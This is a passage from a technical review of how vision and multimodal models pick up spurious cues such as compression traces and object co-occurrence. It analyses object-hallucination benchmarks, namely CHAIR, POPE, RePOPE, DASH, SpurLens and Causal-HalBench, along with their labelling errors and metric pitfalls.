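Adversarial removal targeted only JPEG settings but also reduced the effects of resizing and camera type. Even with both remedies, recovery of the traces stayed above the chance levels of 16.7% for JPEG and 11.1% for camera makers. Each remedy lowered accuracy by about one point, and together they lowered it by 1.7 points. *Invisible Shortcuts* says the remedies do not sacrifice performance, which fits its results for released encoders such as CLIP better than the results in this table.

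The remedies may make up for that drawback on unusual pictures. With the extra augmentation, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches of ImageNet objects, and from 34.5% to 37.7% on a set of artistic and other renditions. But a network trained on greyscale pictures should do better on black-and-white sketches anyway, so these gains don't prove that compression or camera traces were the problem. Adversarial removal also helped many encoders on such tests, especially those most sensitive to the traces, but sometimes harmed DINOv2, which had little sensitivity to remove.

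Making an encoder less sensitive to compression may also make it worse at detecting AI-generated images, since the networks trained with strong JPEG correlations detected them better than the one trained on ordinary ImageNet. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) showed in *Fake or JPEG?* that real and generated images in GenImage, a dataset for training detectors of AI-generated images, differ in compression and size, and that detectors learn those differences. Stojnić and colleagues used another benchmark, but a similar bias there could make sensitivity to compression look more useful than it is.

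### How large the effect is in practice

The natural correlation between JPEG settings and labels is weak in ImageNet. Stojnić and colleagues measured a Cramér's V of 0.047 for the usual 1,000 classes and 0.067 for the full collection of about 21,000. In their experiment, a V of 0.05 would mean that a picture has its class's setting about 9% of the time, instead of the 4.5% expected by chance. Correlations that weak caused no noticeable loss of accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

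Even these values may be too high, because V tends to exceed zero by chance when there are many classes. For 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 classes with no real association, the ordinary formula would give a V of about √(999/1,300,000), or 0.03. For the full collection it would give about 0.04, so its larger number of classes could explain part of the difference between the two datasets.

Networks trained on the full collection were consistently more sensitive than those trained on the 1,000 classes. This agrees with the hypothesis, but the collections also differ in size and variety, and the training methods were not identical. The distraction scores of 2.7 to 4.2 points for ResNet-50 trained on the 1,000 classes come from deliberately unfavourable comparisons. The loss should be smaller in everyday classification, where processing varies independently of the label.

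The risk is greater when an image's source is closely tied to its label. In pathology, hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and a hospital that treats many cancer patients may supply most of the cancer slides. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) warns that such differences could lead to different diagnoses for patients from different centres. It also reports that ten pathology encoders varied widely in robustness.

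Two later studies varied the correlation between source and label, measured by V, in the training data. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) raised V from 0 to 1 and tested 20 encoders on both familiar and unfamiliar sources. Encoders whose features reflected biology more than source generally lost less accuracy as V rose. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) reports the same kind of decline in whole-slide classification, where most combinations of encoder and method performed substantially worse at high V.

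In that last study, the two encoders trained with text, CONCH and KEEP, had the most robust features, whereas Ramos and colleagues found CLIP-type encoders the most sensitive to processing. Training with text therefore doesn't make an encoder sensitive to such traces in every field. This may be because pathology captions describe the tissue and seldom correlate with the scanner, but neither study tests this.

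## Measuring reports of objects that are not in the image

The tests on birds and other animals score the label a model has to choose. A multimodal model writes text instead, so it can also name an object that isn't in the picture, which researchers call object hallucination. A spurious cue can cause this, such as a kitchen that leads the model to mention a sink that isn't there, but so can a blurry picture, a lookalike, or a habit of answering "yes" to every question. The common measures count false reports but don't separate these causes.

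Most of the measures use COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. For each picture, people wrote captions and annotators marked the objects that belong to any of 80 categories, such as person, chair and fork.

### CHAIR: counting false mentions

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) proposed the measure CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. A program makes plural words in a caption singular and uses a list of synonyms to match words to COCO's categories, so that "player" counts as "person". Special rules stop "hot dog" from counting as a dog. A mention is false if its category appears in neither the image's COCO labels nor its human-written captions.

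CHAIR gives two scores:

CHAIRi = false mentions / all mentions of objects

CHAIRs = captions with at least one false mention / all captions

Suppose four captions mention 12 objects in total, and three of these mentions are false. Two of the false mentions are in one caption and the third is in another. CHAIRi is 3/12, or 25%, and CHAIRs is 2/4, or 50%. If the three false mentions were in three different captions, CHAIRi would still be 25%, but CHAIRs would be 75%.

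The program needs both the labels and the human captions because each is incomplete. COCO has a category for dining tables but not for coffee tables, which people also call tables. People writing captions rarely mention everything in a scene. When the researchers used only one of the two sources, the scores rose because the program counted correct mentions as false.

CHAIR counts only objects in the 80 categories, and it doesn't penalise omissions. A model that described every picture as "a photograph" would have a perfect CHAIRs of 0%, while its CHAIRi would be undefined because its captions would mention no objects from those categories.

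### What captioning programs got wrong in 2018

Rohrbach and colleagues tested captioning programs that combined an image network with an LSTM, an older kind of network that writes a sentence one word at a time. Depending on the program, 7.4% to 17.7% of captions for the standard COCO test images mentioned an object that was not in the image, and 5.4% to 12.9% of all object mentions were false.

All but one program named a dining table more often than any other absent object, often after the word "sitting". The programs also tended to mention absent laptops when they captioned pictures of cats. A program called TopDown named absent objects in 8.4% of its captions, and in 11.3% when the test pictures paired objects that had not appeared together in the training captions.

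The usual caption scores didn't reliably detect the problem. One of them, CIDEr, measures how similar a caption is to those written by people. Training TopDown to maximise CIDEr raised that score from 107.6 to 117.2, but also raised the share of captions that mentioned an object that wasn't in the image from 8.4% to 13.6%.

To look for causes, the researchers trained two more models. One predicted objects from the picture alone, and the other predicted each word of a caption from the preceding words alone. One caption was "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but the picture showed no fork. The word model ranked "fork" first for the last word, while the image model's top predictions didn't include it.

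The paper compares five versions of TopDown, most of them with parts removed. The versions that reported more objects not in the image tended to make errors that the word model would have predicted, while those that reported fewer tended to make errors that fitted the image model. The paper attributes the errors predicted by the word model to language priors, which are expectations about which words go together regardless of the image.

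The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from variants of a single program. The language model was also trained on COCO captions, which describe real scenes, so an error that it predicts may also be plausible given the visible setting. Current multimodal models are built and trained differently, so the finding is mainly of historical interest.

### Longer descriptions contain more errors

CHAIR was designed for captions of about nine words, but multimodal models can write a paragraph. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) gave five such models two similar instructions, "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image". The table shows the share of captions that mention an object not in the image (CHAIRs) and the average caption length, presumably in words.

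| Model | Short caption: CHAIRs (%) | Length | Brief description: CHAIRs (%) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 25.4 | 35.8 | 76.8 | 98.5 |
| LLaVA | 32.7 | 64.3 | 62.7 | 90.7 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 15.0 | 11.6 | 36.2 | 45.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 9.5 | 24.7 | 31.5 | 116.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 3.7 | 8.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |

A longer caption has more chances to contain an error. If each mention had a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, a caption with three mentions would contain a false object 14% of the time, and one with ten mentions 40% of the time. InstructBLIP has the lowest scores partly because its captions are so short.

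CHAIRi should be less sensitive to length because it divides by the number of mentions, but for LLaVA it also rose, from 10.5% to 18.8%. So the extra mentions were less accurate than the earlier ones, perhaps because the model had already named the obvious objects and went on to name objects that were only likely to be there. The change of wording also reversed a ranking, as LLaVA's CHAIRi was slightly better than MultiModal-GPT's with the first instruction and slightly worse with the second.

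Researchers still use CHAIR; *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, applies it to detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens, or pieces of words. CHAIR scores are comparable only if the models were given the same instruction and length limit, and even then it helps to know how many of the objects in the image each model mentioned.

### POPE: yes-or-no questions about absent objects

Li and colleagues proposed replacing captions with questions such as "Is there a car in the image?" Their test, POPE, uses 500 COCO pictures with six questions each. Three are about objects in the picture and three about absent ones. The test has three versions, which differ only in how they choose the absent objects:

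- The random version picks them at random.
- The "popular" version picks the objects that are most frequent in the whole dataset.
- The "adversarial" version picks the objects that most often occur together with those in the picture.

For a picture of a bowl and a fork on a dining table, a question might be about a zebra in the random version, a car in the popular version, and a knife in the adversarial version.

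The paper reports each model's share of "yes" answers and its recall, the percentage of present objects for which it answers "yes". Half of the questions are about present objects, so the false "yes" rate, the percentage of absent objects for which the model answers "yes", is twice the share of "yes" answers minus the recall. For InstructBLIP on the random version, this is 2 × 55.2 − 93.9, or 16.5%. The table gives the rates for all five models, in percent.

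| Model | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 16.5 | 31.2 | 44.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 27.0 | 45.8 | 50.1 |
| LLaVA | 90.9 | 94.9 | 98.3 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 92.9 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

InstructBLIP wrongly reports 16.5% of absent objects chosen at random and 44.6% of absent objects that usually accompany what is in the picture. We would expect this from a model that treats the surrounding objects as evidence. But objects that often accompany others, such as people and chairs, also tend to be common in general, so the popular version, which asks about common absent objects, is a better baseline than the random one. Relative to that baseline, co-occurrence raises the rate of false reports by about 13 percentage points for InstructBLIP and 4 for MiniGPT-4.

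Even this difference is only partly an effect of context. Objects found together can look alike, as knives and forks do, so a model may mistake one for the other. An object that usually appears in a scene is also more likely to be there without a label, in which case a correct report of it is counted as an error.

### The habit of answering "yes"

The last three models in the table answer "yes" to nearly everything, whether or not the object is in the picture. Their scores barely change between versions because they could hardly get worse, so the small differences are not evidence that these models ignore context.

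POPE's main score, F1, partly hides this habit. It combines recall with precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that ignores the image and always answers "yes" has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, so its F1 is 66.7%. LLaVA's F1 of 68.7% on the random version is only two points higher. Accuracy is easier to interpret because always answering "yes" scores 50%.

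A milder tendency to answer "yes" is harder to spot. If two models are equally good at telling present objects from absent ones, the one that answers "yes" on weaker evidence will have higher recall and more false reports. A low rate of false reports should therefore always be read together with recall. How readily a model answers "yes" also affects the gap between versions, which can be small both for a very cautious model and for one that nearly always answers "yes".

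Li and colleagues argue that POPE is more stable than CHAIR. LLaVA's F1 on POPE had a standard deviation of 0.78 points across four wordings of the question, compared with 3.22 points for CHAIRi across four wordings of the instruction. But LLaVA was a poor choice for this test because it almost always answers "yes", and a model that does so will have an F1 close to 66.7% however the question is worded.

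Their comparison of the answers with the models' own captions is more convincing. InstructBLIP answered "no" for 1,303 objects, and none of them appeared in its captions. MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,445 objects and mentioned only five of them. But a model may answer "yes" about an object, such as a knife, that it would never have mentioned unprompted. InstructBLIP put a false object in fewer than 4% of its captions but wrongly answered "yes" to 44.6% of the adversarial questions, so neither measure can replace the other.

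### Errors in the COCO labels

POPE treats every unlabelled object as absent. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) checked this assumption by relabelling all 500 images, with two people agreeing on each answer.

| Questions in POPE | Wrong label (%) | Unclear (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Present objects (the same in every version) | 9.3 | 13.8 |
| Absent objects, random | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Absent objects, popular | 2.6 | 4.4 |
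| Absent objects, adversarial | 2.2 | 7.3 |

Most of the wrong labels were on objects listed as present. In COCO, for example, a scooter was labelled as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli. Annotators had also missed some objects that were listed as absent, including people behind glass and a sliver of carrot in coleslaw. The unclear cases depended on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear is a bear.

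Neuhaus and Hein removed the unclear questions and corrected the rest. The table shows how many false "yes" answers four newer models gave before and after these changes, out of about 1,500 questions on absent objects in each version.

| Model | Random, original | Random, corrected | Adversarial, original | Adversarial, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 10 | 29 | 64 | 57 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 12 | 33 | 112 | 85 |
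| Ovis2-8B | 22 | 45 | 132 | 114 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 60 | 111 | 361 | 317 |

The random counts go up because about 140 questions on "present" objects turned out to be about absent ones. Many of these questions involve lookalikes. They now count as tests of false reports in every version, so they cancel out when we subtract one version's count from another's.

For Ovis2-8B, the adversarial version originally produced 110 more false reports than the random one. After the correction, it produced 69 more, a fall of 37%. Across all 17 models in the study, the gap fell by between 28% and 48%. Counting correct or debatable answers as false therefore accounted for a large part of the apparent effect of co-occurrence, but more than half of the effect remained for every model.

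The corrections also changed the ranking of models by F1 score averaged over the three versions. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth, although its score rose from 90.1% to 91.3%. The larger InternVL2.5-78B moved from twelfth to second as its score rose from 88.7% to 94.1%.

The smaller model answered "yes" to 54.0% of the original questions and the larger one to 43.7%. The original labels counted a scooter as a motorcycle, so "yes" was scored as correct and "no" as wrong. Rankings by precision alone or recall alone changed little, so the change in F1 rankings came mainly from how F1 combines the two. A small lead in F1 on POPE is therefore weak evidence that one model recognizes objects more accurately than another.

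In a broader check of COCO, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) relabelled the 5,000 pictures in the validation set and ended up with 40% more objects. Experts who reviewed a sample of 600 pictures found that the original labels missed 13.1% of visible objects. These figures overstate the problem for POPE and CHAIR, which depend only on whether a category is present. If nine people in a crowd have labels, a missing label for the tenth makes no difference.

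### Whether POPE is saturated

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) judged in *DASH* that POPE was saturated, meaning that models do so well on it that their remaining errors reveal little. PaliGemma, a small multimodal model from Google, gave false "yes" answers to 137 of the 4,500 questions about absent objects. The researchers checked those images and found that 35 contained the object and 31 were unclear, which leaves 71 definite errors, or 1.6% of the questions.

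The judgement is fair for cautious models like PaliGemma but too sweeping for others. InternVL2.5-26B still gave a false "yes" to 21% of the adversarial questions after the labels were corrected. POPE can still identify models that answer "yes" too readily, though it no longer separates the best models well. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026), for instance, still uses POPE and adds a second test based on PASCAL VOC.

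POPE covers only 80 kinds of object in a few hundred pictures, so a low error rate on it doesn't rule out frequent errors on other pictures.

### DASH: searching the web for misleading pictures

Augustin and colleagues therefore searched for pictures that reliably produce false reports. Their method, DASH, starts from the name of an object and looks for real photographs that don't contain it but for which the model answers "yes" to "Can you see this object in the image?" It works in four steps:

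1. A language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object without showing it.
2. These descriptions serve as search queries. In a second variant, an image generator turns each description into a picture, and the program adjusts the generator's inputs to make the picture more misleading.
3. For each query, the program retrieves 20 similar photographs from ReLAION-5B, a version of LAION. It keeps those for which the model answers "yes" and an object detector finds no sign of the object.
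4. For each photograph that remains, it retrieves 50 similar ones, tests them in the same way and groups the successful ones into clusters.

The second variant minimises

loss = −log P("yes") − log(1 − D)

where P("yes") is the probability that the multimodal model answers "yes" and D is the detector's confidence that the object is present. The first term makes the picture more misleading, and the second stops the program from simply drawing the object.

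The researchers ran the search for 380 objects on PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, and found more than 19,000 clusters containing about 950,000 photographs. Some of the connections are easy to understand, such as reports of a cello in pictures of sheet music, a fireboat in pictures of police water cannons, and a ptarmigan, a mountain bird, in pictures of mountainsides. Others are stranger, such as PaliGemma's reports of a leopard in pictures of beads, possibly because some beads have a leopard pattern, and a sausage in pictures of baobab trees.

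The detector isn't perfect, so the researchers checked ten photographs per object from one of the searches by hand. The object was present in 5.2% of them, and 7.8% were unclear. Both rates are much lower than the 25.5% and 22.6% they had found among PaliGemma's supposed errors on POPE.

The clusters show that the errors are systematic, because similar pictures lead to the same mistake. They don't identify the exact cue, because the researchers didn't remove the sheet music from a picture and test it again. The number of clusters also doesn't measure how often the model makes mistakes, since a search through billions of pictures can find thousands of misleading ones even if they are rare.

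Many of the pictures also misled models that were not used in the search. On average, Llama 3.2-VL gave a false "yes" for 11% of the pictures, Qwen2-VL-72B for 18% and Prismatic for 60%. Changing Prismatic's image encoder from CLIP to SigLIP, with the same language model, lowered its rate to 43%. However, the SigLIP version also recognised fewer objects that were present (77% against 83%), so some of the improvement may have come from answering "yes" less often in general.

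The team built a benchmark called DASH-B from pictures that misled both Llama 3.2-VL and Qwen2-VL-72B. Two people confirmed that the object was absent from each of the 1,341 misleading pictures, and the team added an equal number that do contain the objects. The table compares DASH-B with POPE's original labels, in percent.

| Model | False "yes" on POPE | False "yes" on DASH-B | Present objects recognised on DASH-B |
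|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 2.7 | 59.1 | 96.8 |
| Ovis2-8B | 5.1 | 55.2 | 98.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 4.2 | 39.9 | 90.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.3 | 23.3 | 95.7 |

(GPT-4o-mini gave a valid answer for only 77.5% of the POPE pictures, and its POPE figure covers those alone.)

The team chose pictures for DASH-B that had already misled two other models, so the rates on it don't describe ordinary use. They do show that a model with few errors on POPE can fail on most pictures of a particular kind. GPT-4o-mini made the most errors on POPE and the fewest on DASH-B, so the two benchmarks rank these four models differently.

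Training on such pictures helps somewhat. Training PaliGemma on misleading pictures together with pictures that showed the objects raised its accuracy on DASH-B by 11.6 points but lowered it on POPE by 0.8 points. The training data included no pictures from DASH-B.

### SpurLens: ranking pictures by a cue

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) starts from possible cues, whereas DASH starts from a model's errors and leaves the cue to be guessed. GPT-4 lists things that often appear in pictures of an object, such as a feeder for "bird", and an object detector ranks pictures by how clearly they show each listed thing. To measure false reports of the object, the researchers use only pictures labelled as not containing it.

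They then take the pictures at the top and bottom of the ranking, 50 from each end for ImageNet and 100 for COCO, and ask the model three versions of the yes-or-no question about each one. For each object, they use the cue with the largest difference between the two ends as the result. The table gives the average percentage of false "yes" answers across all objects. The ratios are calculated from these rounded rates.

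| Model | ImageNet, cue present | Cue absent | Ratio | COCO, cue present | Cue absent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 12.1 | 0.5 | 24 | 13.5 | 1.8 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 18.8 | 1.9 | 10 | 6.8 | 0.3 | 23 |
| Llama 3.2 | 9.0 | 0.5 | 18 | 18.1 | 3.8 | 5 |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 18.4 | 1.0 | 18 | 21.8 | 2.7 | 8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.2 | 0.2 | 26 | 11.2 | 1.4 | 8 |

The paper states that false reports are at least 5 times as frequent with the cue on COCO and at least 18 times as frequent on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure doesn't hold for Qwen3.5, whose ratio is about 10.

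The ratios are more alarming than the error rates. GPT-4o-mini has the highest ratio on ImageNet, but even with the strongest cue it answers correctly about 95% of the time. LLaVA's ratio on COCO is only 8, yet the cue adds 19 percentage points to its error rate. The ratios also depend on which pictures the researchers used. For COCO, they took pictures of other objects of the same broad kind, such as other animals, while for ImageNet they sampled from all the other categories. A picture of an unrelated object rarely leads to a false report, which may be why most of the ImageNet ratios are high.

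Choosing the cue with the largest gap also inflates the result, because the largest of up to 32 gaps is probably partly due to chance. Hosseini and colleagues compared their gaps with a random baseline and concluded that chance doesn't explain them. But the figures describe the strongest cue the method found for each object, not a typical one, and the researchers warn against using them to compare models.

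Missing labels are a more serious concern. A picture with a bird feeder is more likely than most to contain an unlabelled bird, and if it does, "yes" is the right answer. The team left out keyboards, dining tables and sports balls on COCO for this reason. ImageNet gives each picture only one label, but Volkov and colleagues found that many of its pictures show several kinds of object. The human checks in *SpurLens* found 90% to 93% agreement on whether the cue was present, but they don't establish whether the object was absent.

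Another experiment partly addresses this objection. The researchers took pictures that contained the object and withheld the patches showing it from the image encoder. On COCO, Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35.3% of pictures with the cue and 15.1% of those without it. Both rates are much higher than before, perhaps because pictures with holes are unfamiliar or because the hole reveals the object's outline, but the cue still made a difference. On completely black pictures, Qwen2-VL answered "yes" 5.5% of the time and LLaVA never did, which is a rough measure of each model's tendency to answer "yes" when there is nothing to see.

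The cues also affect recognition of objects that are in the image. On COCO, GPT-4o-mini recognised 88.0% of present objects when the strongest cue was visible and 67.6% when it was not. A general tendency to answer "yes" can't explain this difference, since it would apply to both sets of pictures. However, the objects might be smaller or harder to see in pictures without the cue, as in CounterAnimal's uncommon photographs.

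Changing the instructions reduced Qwen2-VL's false reports, but the model also missed more objects that were present. When the instruction named the misleading cue, false reports on pictures with the cue fell from 9.5% to 4.8%, while recognition of present objects in pictures without the cue fell from 91.9% to 88.9%. Having the model describe the picture first lowered these rates further, to 4.0% and 82.3%. Much of the drop in false reports in both cases may therefore come from the model being less willing to report any object.

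### Results for newer models

Most of the models in these studies date from 2023 to 2025. The exception in *SpurLens* is Qwen3.5, a 9-billion-parameter model released in February 2026. It made about half as many false reports as the older Qwen2-VL on COCO pictures with the cue (6.8% against 13.5%), but more on ImageNet (18.8% against 12.1%). The comparison is imperfect because the best cue can differ between the two models, but it gives no reason to think the problem has disappeared.

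*Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 models on questions about several pictures at once. Some questions are about absent objects that usually appear alongside the pictured ones in COCO. The pictures for questions about existence and counting come from a corrected version of COCO, which should reduce the labelling problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 64.4% of all questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 63.1%, while the average for all the models was 36.1%.

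These scores show that even the two leading models, both released in 2025, had trouble keeping track of objects across pictures. The scores don't measure how often a model invents an object in a single photograph, because the benchmark also tests counting, colours and positions, and a model can fail by naming the wrong picture even if it has recognised every object.

### What the tests reveal about the source of the errors

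POPE, DASH and SpurLens all provide evidence that models rely on context, and SpurLens comes closest to identifying the cue. None of them shows where a model learned to do this. Li and colleagues suspect that the cause is how often objects appear in the training data, but a model could learn to associate feeders with birds at several stages. The image encoder is trained on pictures and often their captions, the language model is trained on text, and the combined model is then trained on pictures with questions or descriptions. Birds and feeders probably occur together in all of these data.

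Hosseini and colleagues narrowed this down a little by training linear probes on an image encoder, without any language model. The probes also recognised objects less often when the cue was missing, with an average gap of about 6 points, similar to that of the complete Qwen2-VL. The effect therefore doesn't require a language model. This result traces the reliance to one part of the system, but not to a particular dataset. Tracing it to a dataset would require changing how often the cue and the object occur together in the training data and then retraining, as Stojnić and colleagues did with compression.

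## Co-occurrence in caption data as a cause of false object reports

Many researchers suspect that models learn from captioned images to report absent objects that usually appear with those in the picture. They have mostly tested separate steps in this process instead of changing the captions and retraining a model.

### From a caption to a wrong word

Photographs of desks often show a computer mouse, and some captions mention it. An image encoder trained to match these photographs with their captions can therefore treat a keyboard and a monitor as evidence for the word "mouse". The language model paired with the encoder has learned from text that "mouse" is likely to follow "a desk with a keyboard and a". Training the two networks together may strengthen the association.

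When the trained model describes a picture, it scores every word in its vocabulary and uses those scores to choose the next word. The scores depend on both the picture and the words already written. A picture of a desk without a mouse can therefore lead the model to write "mouse", which makes other office equipment more likely to appear in the rest of the caption.

### When an expectation helps and when it misleads

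Such expectations are often useful. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program that can identify a spatula partly because people commonly use one for cooking.

An invented example shows how an expectation, or prior, should combine with what is visible:

odds after looking = odds before looking × strength of the visual evidence

Suppose 60% of desk pictures contain a mouse, so the odds of a mouse before looking are 60 to 40. In one picture, the visual evidence is 3 to 1 against a mouse. The odds after looking are (60/40) × (1/3) = 0.5, which is a probability of 33%. If only 5% of desk pictures contain a mouse, the same evidence gives odds of (5/95) × (1/3) = 0.018, which is a probability of under 2%.

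Both answers are sound if the percentage is right for the pictures the model is given. The prior causes errors when a model learns the 60% from office photographs and applies it to a school where 5% of desks have a mouse. The model then gives a probability of 33% when it should give 2%.

A model can also misuse a correct prior. If it ignores the visual evidence, the probability goes back to 60% and the model answers "yes". If the encoder has already counted the desk as evidence for a mouse and the language model counts it again, the odds become 1.5 × 1.5 × (1/3) = 0.75, a probability of 43%.

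Priors matter much less when the picture is clear. If a picture shows a bare desk, the evidence against a mouse might be 1,000 to 1, which would reduce even a 60% prior probability of a mouse to about 0.15%. A model that often reports absent objects in clear pictures must therefore be extracting or weighing the visual evidence badly.

### Predictions more skewed than the data

Zhao and colleagues found early evidence that a model can exaggerate the associations in its training data. They used imSitu, a dataset that labels the activity in each picture and who or what takes part in it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training pictures of cooking, but in only 16% of the trained model's predictions for cooking.

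To measure this, they calculated a gender's share for each activity:

b(activity, gender) = pictures with that activity and gender / pictures with that activity and either gender

Bias amplification is the majority gender's share in the model's predictions minus its share in the training data. It averaged 5.0 percentage points over imSitu's activities, and 7.2 points for activities where one gender made up more than 70% of the training pictures. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification. For objects in COCO, the average was 3.6 points. The training captions already associated keyboards and computer mice with men, and this association was more than 10 points stronger in the predictions.

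A forced choice between two answers can produce this effect. Suppose 100 cooking pictures show 67 women and 33 men, and the person's gender is clear in only half of each group. A model that is always right on the clear pictures and answers "woman" on the rest will name a man in 16 or 17 pictures. "Woman" is the best guess for each unclear picture, but every error then labels a man as a woman. This result matches the figure for cooking, though it doesn't prove that the model behind that figure worked this way. Similarly, if 60% of unclear desk pictures contain a mouse, a model that has to report whether each one does could answer yes for nearly all of them.

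The models in this study scored combinations of labels, which made them likely to learn which labels go together. To reduce the resulting amplification, the researchers adjusted those scores across the whole test set to try to bring each share within 5 points of its value in the training data. Amplification on the test sets fell by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. The method depends on the training proportions also being right for the new pictures.

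### Word pairs in LAION-400M

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, compared CLIP's accuracy with how often words appeared together in its training captions. They counted pairs among the 21,718 words that occurred more than 10,000 times in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images.

Raw counts would mix up two things, because a pair can be rare simply because one of its words is rare. The researchers therefore used pointwise mutual information (PMI):

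PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

Here p(a) is the share of captions that contain word a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both words. The product p(a) × p(b) is the share that would contain both if the words were independent. Suppose that "desk" appears in 10,000 of a million captions and "mouse" in 2,000. Chance alone would put both words in 20 captions. If 600 captions contain both, the ratio is 30 and the PMI is 3.4, using natural logarithms. A PMI of zero means that the words occur together as often as chance predicts, and a negative value means less often. (Qu and Xie scale their probabilities differently, but this adds essentially the same constant to every PMI.)

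PMI measures how much one word raises the chance of another, so it is different from the prior in the desk example. That chance can still be low when PMI is high, as with these invented counts, where only 6% of the desk captions mention a mouse. Captions also leave out much of what a picture shows, and Qu and Xie acknowledge that they did not check the word counts against human labels of the images.

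The main test used 200,000 word pairs in which one word named an ImageNet category and the other named or described something visible. A language model wrote a caption for each pair, and an image generator made a picture from the caption. CLIP then had to identify the ImageNet category. Later tests used real photographs and LLaVA, which is built on CLIP. The accuracy gap in the table is the difference in accuracy between the 5% of inputs with the highest PMI and the 5% with the lowest.

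| Test | Correlation between PMI and accuracy | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, generated pictures | 0.97 | 14 |
| CLIP, edited ImageNet photographs | 0.75 | 10 |
| LLaVA, questions about text in pictures | 0.70 | 15 |
| LLaVA, open-ended questions | 0.62 | 15 |
| LLaVA, yes-or-no questions | 0.80 | 4 |

The correlation of 0.97 is less impressive than it looks, because it must describe averages over many pictures. CLIP's answer for a single picture is either right or wrong, which would not produce a correlation this high. The correlation means that average accuracy rises steadily with PMI, and the 14-point gap measures how much PMI matters. Model size made little difference, with a gap of 14.8 points for the smallest of four CLIP models and 13.4 for the largest.

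The image generator may account for part of the drop in accuracy, since it also learned from existing pictures and might draw unusual combinations badly. Qu and Xie addressed this by pasting a small picture of a second object onto a real ImageNet photograph, at a random position and covering at most a tenth of the image. With a real photograph of the main object, accuracy still fell when the pasted object rarely appeared with it in captions.

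Further training on such edited photographs reduced the gap from 10 points to 1 on new photographs edited in the same way, but it made almost no difference on the generated pictures. CLIP had apparently learned to handle pasted objects rather than unusual pairs in general.

### Missed objects and false reports

The LLaVA results are harder to interpret. For each question, Qu and Xie averaged the PMI over all pairs of words in the question and the correct answer. If the question and answer naturally go together, a language model can guess the answer without using the picture, which would also produce a correlation with PMI. A LLaVA built on OpenAI's CLIP, which was not trained on LAION-400M, showed almost the same pattern. Qu and Xie suggest this is because web datasets share similar word pairings, but word associations the language model learned from text could also explain it.

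All these tests measure whether a model finds an object that is present. They show that CLIP tends to miss a broom when it appears with objects not usually found near it. A false report is the opposite error, in which the model names an object that is absent. The same prior could cause both errors by lowering the score of an unlikely object that is present and raising the score of a likely object that is absent. CLIP's wrong answers on the generated pictures might reveal whether it favoured likely but absent objects, but the accuracy figures don't show which wrong answers it gave.

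Qu and Xie's test of LLaVA's "yes" answers comes closest to measuring false reports. LLaVA answered "yes" more often when the words in a question had a higher PMI (a correlation of 0.77). They conclude that it tends to say "yes" to such questions whatever the picture shows. However, they used only questions for which "yes" was correct, so the result could also mean that LLaVA recognises familiar combinations more easily. Testing their conclusion requires questions for which the correct answer is "no".

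### Replacing an object with an unlikely one

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-HalBench*, asked such questions before and after changing a picture. They took 757 COCO photographs and used an image-editing model to replace one object in each with another that rarely appears in that kind of scene. Discarding poor edits by hand left 1,387 new pictures. They then asked about absent objects that often appear with the removed object. If the removed object had been causing false reports, replacing it should reduce them.

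The table shows the percentage of false "yes" answers to these questions and how often the models recognised another object that was in both versions of the picture.

| Model | False "yes", original | False "yes", edited | Present object recognised, original | Present object recognised, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 18.9 | 17.8 | 90.9 | 86.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 5.2 | 5.0 | 82.8 | 79.2 |
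| Kimi-VL-A3B | 24.8 | 14.6 | 91.0 | 85.6 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 21.9 | 19.1 | 89.8 | 86.6 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 27.6 | 20.5 | 88.9 | 86.1 |

False reports fell for all five models, by 10.2 points for Kimi-VL but only 0.2 for LLaVA-OneVision. Most false reports remained, perhaps partly because the rest of the scene still suggested the absent object.

Recognition of the present object also fell. Xu and colleagues attribute this to co-occurrence, since an object that usually appears with it was gone. But editing may also make a model less likely to answer "yes" to any question, which would lower both rates. For three of the models, recognition fell more than false reports did. Kimi-VL and InternVL2.5 provide better evidence for co-occurrence because their false reports fell much more than recognition. A useful control would replace the object with one that fits the scene equally well, to measure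 the effect of editing alone.

### Masked objects in training pictures

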